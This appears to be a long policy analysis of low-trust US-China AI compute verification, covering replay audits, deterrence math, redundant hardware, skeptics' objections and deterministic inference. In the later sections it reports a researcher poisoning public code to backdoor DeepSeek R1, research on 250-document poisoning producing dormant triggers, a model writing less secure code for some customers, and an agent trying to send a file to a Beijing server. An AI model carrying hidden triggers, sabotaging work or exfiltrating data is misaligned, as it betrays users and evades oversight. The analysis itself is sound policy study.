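Cankaya argues that exact replay of inference requires little overhead. Replay in the audit room requires the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together. Only that last number changes from moment to moment, so the prover can log it as a single integer. Cankaya built an emulator that has reproduced the arithmetic of Qwen3 4B, a small open model, in software. It is a proof of concept that nobody has yet optimized for speed.

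Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the audit room, so that the verifier's devices would never handle the prover's data. These proofs take a lot of computation, but the prover could generate them for a random sample of requests instead of every request. In one published test, a single Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, or about 108 proofs a day. Cankaya calculates that 100 such chips, 0.05% of a fleet of 200,000, could produce nearly 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, the verifier could say with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times as large, each proof would take about ten times as much computation if the scaling seen in the test continues. However, current systems usually reveal the model's architecture, and nobody has yet built such a proof that accounts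 for the exact rounding behavior of AI chips.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a separate design that also avoids trust in the other side's hardware. The verifier records commitments to encrypted traffic and later asks the prover to show that a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output well. The better the prediction, the less room the output has to carry results from undeclared work.

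### Deterring a state that wants to stay hidden

No arrangement of splitters and guards will stop every conceivable attack by a major intelligence service. Cankaya argues that it doesn't have to, and borrows a model from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A covert adversary is willing to cheat but only if it can avoid exposure. Let p be the chance of detection, C the cost of exposure and G the gain from cheating. Cheating is deterred, in this model, when

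p × C > G.

Suppose exposure would harm a state 20 times as much as a successful violation would benefit it. Any chance of detection above 5% is then enough to deter it. A conventional defender has to stop every attack, but a defense that misses 19 violations out of 20 can still be useful here, because a state that needs many violations to get anywhere has to stay hidden every time. If the checks are independent, 50 attempts at 5% each give a 92% chance of at least one detection (1 − 0.95^50).

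The inequality also implies that no amount of monitoring deters a state whose gain is larger than the cost of exposure, since p cannot exceed 1. A government that expected a decisive military lead from one secret training run might judge its gain to be that large. The cost depends on how other governments respond and whether they do so in time, which engineers cannot settle. The true value of p is also uncertain, because a state could rehearse in private before risking anything. Cankaya acknowledges this and replies that the state would still have to defeat every layer of the real system at once, on every attempt.

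The model seems to suit the verifier better than the prover. A treaty can survive some small-scale undetected cheating, but a prover cannot recover a secret once the verifier has it. The model also treats adversaries as governments that fear exposure. One reader of the draft's online version, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, pointed out that a misaligned AI pursuing its own aims through permitted channels might have no such fear.

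### Two blocs' parts in one machine

Aarne and Petrie apply redundancy closer to the AI chip. Their guarantee processor, the record-keeping chip described earlier, would come in two versions built to the same specification, with each bloc designing and manufacturing one. Everything would pass through both, and the device could lock down if their outputs did not match. Each version would block a backdoor in the other. A country outside both blocs could rely on the pair as long as it believed the blocs were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie think this is most feasible with only two blocs, and that it would still be workable if the overhead rose from, say, 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost.

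They suggest protecting the mechanism that compares the two outputs with nested enclosures, one bloc's tamper-proof box inside the other's, so that an intruder would have to get through both. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)*, keeps the processor and the enclosure functionally separate, partly because different parties may need to design and make them.

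The blocs could also avoid duplication by swapping roles. Bloc A would build the enclosures for bloc B's chips, and B would build those for A's. Each bloc would want the enclosures it builds to be as strong as possible, because a weak one would help its rival cheat. A might leave itself a hidden way in, but it could do little with that if B kept A's people away from the chips.

Aarne and Petrie do not think the swap would work for the guarantee processor. An enclosure only keeps people out, whereas the processor can control what the AI chip does, for example by preventing it from running without a valid license. If A had built that processor, a deliberate flaw could let A restrict B's chips in ways B had not agreed to, without physical access to them.

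A lockdown after a mismatch raises a similar worry, since a fault in one bloc's processor could halt the other bloc's machines. In Cankaya's audit room, a disagreement delays a verdict while the data center keeps serving customers. Governments would probably find that easier to accept.

### What a second device is worth

Suppose an attacker can compromise any one device with probability q, and that compromising one device makes compromising another no more likely. The probability of compromising both of two particular devices is then q². If q is 1%, an illustrative figure, that probability is 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000.

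A prover that wants to fake compliance can make its own device output whatever it likes, so that device gives the verifier no protection. The verifier's risk is therefore q when only the two rivals' devices are used. It falls to q² only if the third party's cluster is also used and the prover has no special influence over the third party. Similarly, with Aarne and Petrie's paired processors, each bloc's protection against the other depends entirely on its own chip.

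Adding a second device is easier than making sure the two fail independently. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a shared flaw that opens every device, perhaps in a component or software that all the suppliers use. If there is no shared flaw, each device has a 0.9% chance of a flaw of its own. A single device still fails about 1% of the time, but two now fail together with probability 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009², which is about 0.108%, or 1 in 925. The table extends these illustrative numbers to three devices.

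| Devices the attacker must compromise | No shared flaw | 0.1% chance of a shared flaw | Every flaw shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Two | 0.01% | 0.108% | 1% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 0.100% | 1% |

In the middle column, the third device adds almost nothing, so the money would be better spent on finding and removing whatever the devices have in common. Cankaya therefore wants components from independent sources and little shared code. Independent sources are hard to find for advanced chips, since TSMC makes nearly all of them, but easier to find for the simple circuits in a tap. This advice also conflicts with the previous section's suggestion that everyone adopt a good open-source design. Manufacturing the same open design separately protects two blocs against tampering in each other's factories, but a flaw in the design would affect both.

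### Objections and replies

The system can monitor only the data centers where someone has installed it. A commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objected that the rivals would need, at a minimum, chip tracking that both trust, because a government working with its own companies could build facilities the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed and called this an upstream problem whose solutions are more political than technical. Treating it separately is reasonable, but it leaves out what may be the weakest part of any agreement, since Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Another commenter added that expensive monitoring would push serious work onto unmonitored machines.

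That commenter also doubted that exact replay was realistic, because every layer of software has to behave identically and any update could change that behavior. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has made the inference code for its V4 model fully deterministic. The commenter conceded the point for inference but not for training.

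Training is harder to verify because each step depends on the state left by the step before, so the auditors need large snapshots of the run. The chips also exchange far more data with one another than with the outside world, so the perimeter may have to enclose the whole cluster. The alternative is to tap the much faster internal links, and Cankaya thinks the taps would probably have to record random samples of the traffic. For training spread across several data centers, Cankaya's comments suggest sampling the links between them in a way the prover cannot predict. Cankaya would begin with inference and rely on audits of finished models until training verification is ready. The system could therefore help confirm that a cluster runs only inference, but it would not yet show that a permitted training run had stayed within its limits.

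Honest faults could do as much damage as cheating. A failed hash looks the same whether the cause was a violation, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Redundancy makes this worse, because an error on any machine can cause a disagreement. If three clusters audit a million items a day and each makes an honest error once in ten million items (again, illustrative numbers), they will disagree about once every three days. Treating every disagreement as a breach will wreck the treaty, but the verifier can't dismiss them all without giving up deterrence. Cankaya proposes extensive testing to learn what ordinary faults look like, and an agreed series of deeper investigations that ends by attributing each case to error or malice. The draft does not specify what those investigations would involve.

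Commenters on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* worried about the AI "inspector agents" that would judge whether a use was forbidden. They expected the agents to raise so many false alarms that a verifier might start to disregard real violations too. One commenter thought the ambiguity would be worst in audits of finished models, which are Cankaya's stopgap for training. The worry is reasonable, but it applies to some rules more than others. The question of whether the weights match an approved model, for example, has a definite answer. A treaty that limited automatic verdicts to such questions would have fewer disputes, though it would also cover less.

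Finally, the design is still a draft. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* reports no hardware test. Its software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built active wardens that run at such speeds, but on programmable network switches and without the cross-checks between rivals. By the paper's estimate, a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Cankaya lists more basic open questions, including how to install the taps securely, how to power them, and how a device could raise an alarm that a hostile state cannot suppress.

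### Amodo's pilot

Amodo's recomputation system is a pilot of part of this design. According to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, it combines network taps with a replay method called DiFR. DiFR is a statistical check that allows for small rounding differences, so the pilot does not depend on exact replay. The firm has not said how often the pilot catches a false claim or how much it slows the servers. It also does not describe a setup that includes a rival's equipment, which the case for unilateral trust depends on.

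Amodo Design is also working on packet hashing, power analysis, tap design and memory wipes. In a memory wipe, the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then requests random pieces back under a time limit to show that no space was left for anything else. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their built-in drives. The firm is also testing whether passive splitters work on the fastest links inside a data center, which will help determine whether taps could be deployed there quickly.

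Progress is uneven. *Fides*, an open-source test version of a packet-hashing tap, summarizes a status report in which Amodo graded the 17 engineering workstreams that the tap-and-replay approach needs. Four were active, six had not started and most of the rest were not on track. Amodo graded memory wipes "uncertain". *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* reports no known prototype that met the thresholds for confidence that checks on inference would substantially slow forbidden training.

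## The case against building the tools with a rival

Even the low-trust design requires American and Chinese engineers to negotiate over equipment and inspect it side by side. Skeptics in both countries think such contact would do more harm than good. They mostly write about espionage, imported technology or AI cooperation in general, and few discuss verification tools. Some of their arguments apply to verification better than others.

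### What the skeptics claim

Opponents of joint work make three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a rival will use the work to steal technology. The second is that a rival will cheat no matter what anyone builds, so the tools will give false comfort. The third is that a country can get the same benefit by working in parallel with its rival, or with allies only. The table shows what would follow if each claim were true.

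| Claim | Joint engineering | Separately built tools | An AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival will steal technology | Too costly | Possible, if they leak little | Possible |
| The rival will cheat regardless | Pointless | Pointless | Unsafe |
| Parallel or allied work is as good | Unnecessary | The better choice | Possible |

Only the claim about cheating is an argument against an agreement itself. Someone who believes it has no reason to prefer tools built separately to tools built jointly, since both would fail.

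### Theft

In April, an AI policy director at the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, testified about theft to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The testimony, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), described three ways Chinese companies and spies obtain American AI technology. It was about AI in general, not verification.

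One is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, counted more than 16 million exchanges with its models that were used for this, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Another is recruiting insiders. In January, a jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and trade secret theft for taking more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI technology. The last is hacking, which Mahmood considers a serious threat to model weights.

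None of these thefts began with a joint research project. Distillation requires only an account with the company, so keeping Chinese engineers away from verification work would not stop it. The Ding case is more relevant, because the stolen files covered the operation of Google's AI data centers. Engineers have to know something about how data centers work to design a network tap or a replay cluster, so a joint project would give a rival's engineers a legitimate reason to ask for that information.

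China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 strengthens the objection. It requires companies to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work" (quoted in Fedasiuk 2026, *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*). Mahmood reads the law as binding every Chinese citizen. A Chinese engineer could join a verification project in good faith and still have to report to the security services afterward. American critics can also point to the exchanges between US and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories in the 1990s, which ended amid accusations of espionage.

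Mahmood adds that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions did their undergraduate degrees in China. This figure doesn't measure how many of them passed on secrets. If it does indicate a risk, that risk already exists inside the leading laboratories, and a few dozen visiting engineers would add little to it. However, the visitors would answer to the Chinese government rather than an American employer.

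The claim about theft is a good argument against a shared laboratory next to a working frontier cluster, but a much weaker one against exchanging specifications or inspecting a glass splitter that holds no secrets.

### False comfort

American lawmakers have come closest to making the claim about cheating when warning about Chinese models. In a joint report with the Select Committee in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that these models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The committees' chairmen compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen argue that an AI model would be harder to remove because people can copy,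 adapt and rename it.

The committees were investigating Chinese models in American products, but their finding would also matter to a treaty that relied on tests. If an evaluation can miss a behavior that appears only under certain conditions, a state could submit a dangerous model and have it pass.

An invented example shows how a faulty tool misleads. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is cheating, and it has a tool that catches 90% of cheats and raises no false alarms. After a clean result, the chance of cheating falls to

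(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4%.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a cheating rival has secretly disabled the tool. The tool then catches only 45% of cheats, and the chance of cheating after a clean result is about 19%. A government that mistakenly believes the chance is 4% may cut back on satellites and spies, or hold back its own AI program, and end up worse off than with no tool at all. If a cheating rival is certain to have disabled the tool, a clean result provides no information, and the chance of cheating stays at 30%.

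The damage in this example comes from overconfidence, so a government can reduce it by assuming the worse figure and keeping its other sources of intelligence. It can also prefer tools whose failures it could detect on its own. These measures don't help if the rival will defeat everything, but there is little evidence that it will. The distillation campaigns broke companies' terms of service, and the companies that ran them seem to have faced few consequences. They don't show what a government would risk under a treaty, where exposure could end the agreement and free the other side to race.

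In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) replies to the skeptics that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. This seems right, but someone still has to detect the warning signs, and both governments have to trust the tools used to detect them.

The US government is already moving to restrict Chinese technology in sensitive places. In October, the Department of Homeland Security ordered DeepSeek's technology removed from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). A Hoover Institution news digest (2026) lists an August Reuters story that the Trump administration was drafting a ban on Chinese data center devices. Depending on its wording, such a ban could cover a verification device with Chinese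 parts, even if American engineers had helped design it.

### The H20 dispute

Chinese officials have similar fears about the kind of hardware that verification would use. In July 2025, the US government said it would let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a reduced-performance chip the company had made for China to comply with export controls. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's alleged backdoor risks and submit documents. The regulator used "backdoor" to mean a hidden way for outsiders to track or control the chip, which is broader than a flaw for faking compliance.

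The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone a remote way to access or control them. A few days later, its chief security officer argued against adding such features, saying hackers could exploit a built-in off-switch.

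The lawmakers' main proposal was the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House. Within 180 days of becoming law, the original version would have required export-controlled chips to have a way to verify their location. It would also have required sellers to report diverted chips. It did not require an off-switch, but Representative Bill Foster, who backed the House bill, had also spoken of preventing unlicensed chips from starting up, so the regulator did not invent the idea.

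After the summons, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200. By then, Nvidia was developing optional software that could help customers confirm where their chips were.

The location check in an export control and the one in a treaty can be technically identical. They differ in who runs the server that times the chip's reply, whose chips have to answer and what happens if they don't. Under the American bills, China would have revealed where its chips were and learned nothing in return. A treaty could let Beijing locate American chips too, but Chinese officials would still need convincing that the check did nothing else. Nvidia could not prove its denial of backdoors either, because a chip that advanced is too complex to inspect fully.

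### Suspicion of American software and motives

In 2026, the argument spread from chips to software. In July, a vulnerability database run by China's industry ministry warned of a security backdoor in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The alleged flaw could send users' locations and identifying details to the company without their consent, according to CNA's *China warns of 'security backdoor' in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, argued more broadly that real security requires independent control of the whole hardware and software supply chain, in an editorial republished in People's Daily's *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (2026). If China applied this rule strictly, it could not rely on any verification device with American parts. It could still let the United States rely on one, provided Chinese engineers could confine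 it.

The US Commerce Department gave Beijing another reason for caution when it used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests the order may have shown governments around the world why they need AI that another country cannot switch off.

Chinese critics also doubt American motives. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and for tighter chip controls on China to preserve the American lead. Experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) said that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both aim to contain China. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to the state broadcaster, had already warned that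 safety talks could serve the same purpose.

These objections are to American motives, not to inspectors or monitoring devices, but they suggest what an objection to verification might look like. Equipment that tells Washington which chips a Chinese cluster uses, and how heavily, would help American officials decide what to restrict next. China has also resisted making inspections easy to approve. In the final months of negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, its diplomats held out for a higher voting threshold for on-site inspections, and the treaty requires approval from 30 of the 51 members of its executive council.

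Chinese opinion is less uniform than the editorials suggest. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, 2026), written with Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, distinguishes skepticism about a slowdown from rejection of one. It reports that many Chinese commentators questioned Amodei's motives or the feasibility of slowing down, but some influential policy experts privately expressed interest in it as a response to growing risks. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a Beijing security conference that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026). In November, the Communist Party's theory journal warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026),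 though some readers take that as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

### What is known about backdoors in Chinese models

As of early August 2026, nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese AI model, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), which summarizes the findings of Viola Zhou at the news site Rest of World. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* similarly reported that US officials' fear of hidden backdoors had never been backed by solid evidence. A record of Chinese developers hiding backdoors in their models would have given Americans good reason to expect them in joint tools too. Researchers have documented censorship in these models, but users can observe it and developers can train much of it away.

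The security firm Hirundo asked Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder to write the same kinds of application for different customers. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports that the model was 19% more likely to produce a hackable application for a US defense contractor than for a Chinese one. When the customer was a pro-democracy group in Hong Kong, applications were 28% more likely to expose users' secrets to one another. Telling the model to write secure code did not remove the bias. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) also covers the study.

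An ordinary test would probably miss this dependence on the customer's identity, since few testers think to vary the customer. But it doesn't show that anyone planted it. Hirundo closed the gaps by removing what it calls the model's alignment with the Communist Party, which fits either sabotage or a side effect of political training. The increases are also relative, so a 19% rise could take the rate of hackable applications from 10% to 11.9%, or from 50% to 59.5%. Hirundo sells this kind of repair, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

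In the other case, the Canadian AI company Cohere, which competes with Alibaba, said that a newer Alibaba model had tried to send a test file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* (2026). The security firm Check Point replayed the moment 64 times to investigate (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). A single attempted upload is alarming, but it isn't enough to tell whether the AI agent was following an instruction hidden in training or chose a bad destination by mistake.

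Mahmood describes a well-known case in which a lone Western researcher deliberately planted a backdoor in a Chinese model. In 2025, the researcher put text in public code repositories, correctly guessing that AI companies would train on it. DeepSeek did, and the researcher could then bypass the safety guardrails of its R1 model. This doesn't contradict Zhou's finding if that finding is about backdoors planted by a model's developers. Mahmood concludes that Chinese intelligence could do far more to American models.

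The absence of publicly reported backdoors is only weak evidence that none exist, because planted backdoors are hard to find. Fedasiuk cites research in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant one in a model with 13 billion parameters. The backdoor stays inactive until someone supplies a specific input, so the model can pass every standard test before then. Fedasiuk still opposes a ban on Chinese models, which people can download from dozens of sites, and prefers minimum security standards and disclosure of where a model came from.

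Verification equipment is also only loosely comparable to an AI model. Engineers can inspect a circuit that only hashes packets, but nobody can work out a model's purpose by reading its 13 billion parameters. Hidden triggers are a far greater concern in AI agents that would judge whether a cluster's work breaks the rules, so a state would be unwise to let its rival train them.

### Working in parallel

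The Carnegie proposal for "AI safety in parallel" is a moderate version of the case for separate work. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes that each country reduce the risks from its own AI because doing so serves its own security, whatever the other does. The two countries would exchange limited information on emerging threats and on ways to detect and control dangerous capabilities. Experts could discuss less sensitive topics in unofficial meetings.

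Sheehan's rough test is that a technique is worth sharing even with an adversary if it makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. If a technical exchange looks too risky, the two sides can discuss their general approach to testing instead. Neither side has to take the other at its word. American officials who hear that China takes a risk "very seriously" can ask follow-up questions to learn whether anyone there has thought hard about it. Sheehan would also keep the talks separate from export controls, and walk away if China offered safety work only in return for chips.

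Each government might also do better to build up its own testing staff first, because a joint verification project would draw on the few qualified people it has. The Asia Society analysts find that neither government has an institution that combines technical skill in testing models with the authority to act on the results. They blame this gap for the collapse of the 2024 dialogue, which was staffed by generalist diplomats and security officials. America's main testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has only 20 to 30 full-time employees and has received $30 million since 2023, according to Mahmood.

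Working with allies would avoid much of the exposure. British or Canadian engineers could act as a hostile prover and try to defeat an American tap, which would teach the Americans most of what they needed to know about its faults. The Americans would learn less about Huawei's chips and about which features Chinese officials would refuse to have in their buildings.

Parallel work suits safety better than it suits verification. A country has its own reasons to stop its models from helping terrorists, so it may do that without a treaty. It has much less reason to obey a cap on training while a rival ignores it, and even if it learns that the rival's experts understand the danger, it still can't tell whether the rival is obeying the cap. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and accepts that the approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

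A tool that one side has built alone also needs the other side's permission to operate. An American monitor is useless if China won't let it into a data center in Guizhou. The H20 episode suggests that the Chinese regulator might ask for proof that the device contained nothing hidden, and that the American supplier would have only its word and some documents to offer. Americans would be just as suspicious of a sealed device from Huawei.

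This reply is strongest for complex devices. Under Cankaya's design, a prover could allow the verifier's tap without trusting it, but only if both sides had already agreed on the splitters, the relays and the message format. Two programs working without contact could each spend years on equipment that the other would reject. Starting with an exchange of lists of unacceptable features, such as radio transmitters or remote off-switches, would reveal few secrets and avoid some of that waste.

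## Does verification research advance AI capabilities?

An exchange that gives away no secrets can still strengthen a rival if the research makes AI itself better. Verification research could improve everyone's models, or it could produce a differential advance, which changes the gap between the United States and China. Only a differential advance would be a reason not to work with a rival in particular. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a gain in dangerous capabilities for everyone might be a reason not to do the research at all, even alone. American officials mostly assume that their country is ahead, so they worry that the research would help China catch up faster.

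### Confirming a claim and discovering a fact

The usual argument that verification research won't advance capabilities is that verification tools only check what the prover already knows. Bucknall and colleagues illustrate this with training data. An evaluator might examine a finished model to find out what data its developer used, and good methods for doing so could help a competitor copy the developer's recipe. A verifier instead receives the model and a stated dataset, and checks the developer's claim to have trained the model on that dataset. The developer, as the prover, learns nothing new from the result, and the verifier learns only whether the developer was honest.

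The distinction holds only if the verifier can't freely choose which claims to check. A verifier who could demand a check on any claim could work out a recipe by asking enough yes-or-no questions, since 20 answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. A treaty would need to fix the list of claims in advance.

The reassurance also covers only what a finished tool reveals. The argument is much weaker for whatever engineers have to invent to make the tool work, which can advance AI capabilities as a side effect.

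### Formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. In one method, model checking, software searches the states a system can reach for one that breaks a stated rule. This can reveal flaws that nobody had noticed, which is why Bucknall and colleagues treat formal verification as an exception to their argument. Fixing such flaws could make an AI system reliable enough for jobs it couldn't do before. However, Bucknall and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing methods were inadequate for language models and complex agents.

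Formal methods already help AI developers in a more modest way. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes adding Z3, a theorem prover from 2008, to the compiler that turns code into instructions for the chip. Some of the compiler's shortcuts require proof that a piece of integer arithmetic, such as a calculation of where data sits in memory, always has a certain property. Z3 supplies that proof and adds a few seconds to compilation. DeepSeek calls the effect substantial but gives no figure for the speedup.

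A treaty would mostly need proofs about small programs, such as the firmware in a monitoring device. Better tools for proving things about such programs would probably help the follower slightly more than the leader, because a country with fewer chips has more reason to get extra speed from each one. Joint work would hardly change this, since the Z3 solver has been public for years. If researchers ever learn to prove useful things about whole models, the leader would benefit first because it has the strongest models to examine. If the methods were published, the follower could then use them on its own models.

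### Making a computation repeat exactly

Exact replay often fails with ordinary AI software because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. On a machine that keeps four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 1,000 because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 0.4 + 0.4 + 1,000 gives 1,001.

In September 2025, the American startup Thinking Machines Lab showed that batching is the main reason a model can give different answers to the same prompt. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums, so one person's answer can change because other people are using the service. Many programmers, including Willison (2025), had instead blamed the unpredictable order in which a chip's many cores finish their work. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing only the load on SGLang, a popular open-source program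 for running models, changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school math problems. An honest prover could fail an exact replay for the same reason.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, a model gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs. The new kernels also slowed inference by about 61.5%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

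The company had published its kernels, so others could start improving them at once. Twelve days later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34%. SGLang's developers had also worked with the team behind the training framework slime to run the same training twice with identical results. *Rollout Cards* (2026) attributes slime to THUDM, a research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so Chinese researchers were among the first to use the American work.

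Progress since then has been uneven. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025), Zhang, Ding and colleagues made outputs match even when different numbers of chips share the work. This would let a small audit cluster replay work from a larger one, but it made inference 22% to 63% slower. *LLM-42* (January 2026) found that a single request for repeatable output could cut the throughput of a whole batch by 56%. The paper suggested that this slowdown was why repeatable inference was largely confined to debugging and verification.

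By November, Xin and colleagues had reduced the extra time per word fragment of output to between 4% and 17%. They kept the fast kernels and fixed only the few settings that let the batch affect which kernel is used. An auditor with the same model, hardware, software and settings could then replay any request and compare the outputs bit by bit. With a different type of chip, the outputs might not match.

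DeepSeek had meanwhile extended the idea to training. Its V4 report describes kernels that make results match bit for bit from the first stage of training through inference, with "minimal performance overhead". The company wanted them for debugging and tracing the causes of sudden training failures, not for outside inspection. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) also describes DeepSeek's training software as deterministic from end to end. This partly answers the commenter who doubted that Cankaya's exact replay could work for training, although auditors would still need large snapshots of the run.

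### Whether repeatable computation makes better models

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, usually uses two programs. One generates the answers, and the other adjusts the model's weights to make good answers more likely. Both run the same model but round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same words. The training method relies on these probabilities matching, and when they don't, errors can build up until training makes the model worse.

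The cleanest test is a ByteDance study, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), which compared ordinary software with a version that differed only in making the two programs match exactly. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) made a similar comparison on a larger model but stopped after 50 training steps. The table shows these experiments and two others, all four in mathematics.

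| Experiment | Ordinary software | Exactly matched software |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 1.7 billion parameters | 60% of first attempts correct | 73% correct |
| ByteDance's study, 30 billion parameters | Validation score fell from 0.293 to 0.067 | Validation score rose to 0.534 |
| Xin and colleagues, 1.5 billion parameters | Training reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 | Training reward reached 0.843 |
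| Jiang, 35 billion parameters | Similar reward | Similar reward, with each step taking 25% longer |

Jiang's run may have been too short to show a benefit, since the ordinary run in ByteDance's study began to deteriorate only after step 280. But Jiang also cites a report from the AI company Fireworks in which an ordinary run collapsed much earlier, around step 20, while a matched run stayed stable.

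These comparisons probably overstate the gain, because a competent developer has easier ways to prevent a collapse. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) left the mismatch in place and stabilized training on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters by reducing the size of each training update once the model's answers suddenly grew longer. ByteDance's study itself found that a well-chosen combination of statistical corrections came close to the exact version.

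The benefit may also depend on the kind of model. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found some unusually large mismatches in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. The mismatch was mostly close to zero in a dense model, which uses all its parameters. But the small model that Zhang, Ding and colleagues trained was dense and still improved, so model type can't be the whole explanation.

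Exact repeatability therefore seems to advance capabilities, mainly by making training more reliable. But AI developers already have their own reasons to pursue it, and a verification project would add only a little to their efforts. The follower probably gains somewhat more from publication, because it gets the method without paying for the research and because it has fewer chips, so a failed run wastes a larger share of them. The leader also benefits when the follower publishes. For example, LMSYS (2026) announced that SGLang and a companion training program could run and train DeepSeek-V4 on the day of its release.

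The main risk of a differential advance comes from what American engineers might share in a joint project, such as unpublished tricks for keeping exact computation fast on a frontier cluster. The partners could avoid this risk by developing replay on public models and open-source software, then separately adapting it to their own clusters. They could also settle for a statistical method such as DiFR, which Amodo's pilot used, but this would leave the prover more room to hide information.

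### Secure hardware and faster adoption

Some advocates of secure hardware present one side effect, faster adoption of AI, as a selling point. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, argue that a guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure would remove barriers to the use of AI. They compare today's AI market to the used-car market before odometers, when buyers hesitated because they couldn't tell how far a car had been driven. That market thrived once sellers could prove the mileage.

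AI developers have a similar problem. To prove that a model passed a safety test, a developer may have to hand it to an outside auditor, and customers still can't be sure that the model they use is the one the auditor tested. A chip that attested that a model had passed the test and was the one in use would let a hospital or bank rely on a model it couldn't inspect. Ammann and Dalrymple add that the same hardware could protect weights from theft and let the United States export chips widely with built-in limits on their use.

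None of this makes a model smarter, but it makes more people willing to use one. That is good for the hospital but a risk for a government worried about a rival's armed forces, because an intelligence service that now refuses to run a rented model on classified files might start doing so. More customers also bring in more revenue for the next training run. Ammann and Dalrymple expect strong effects on adoption but do not estimate their size.

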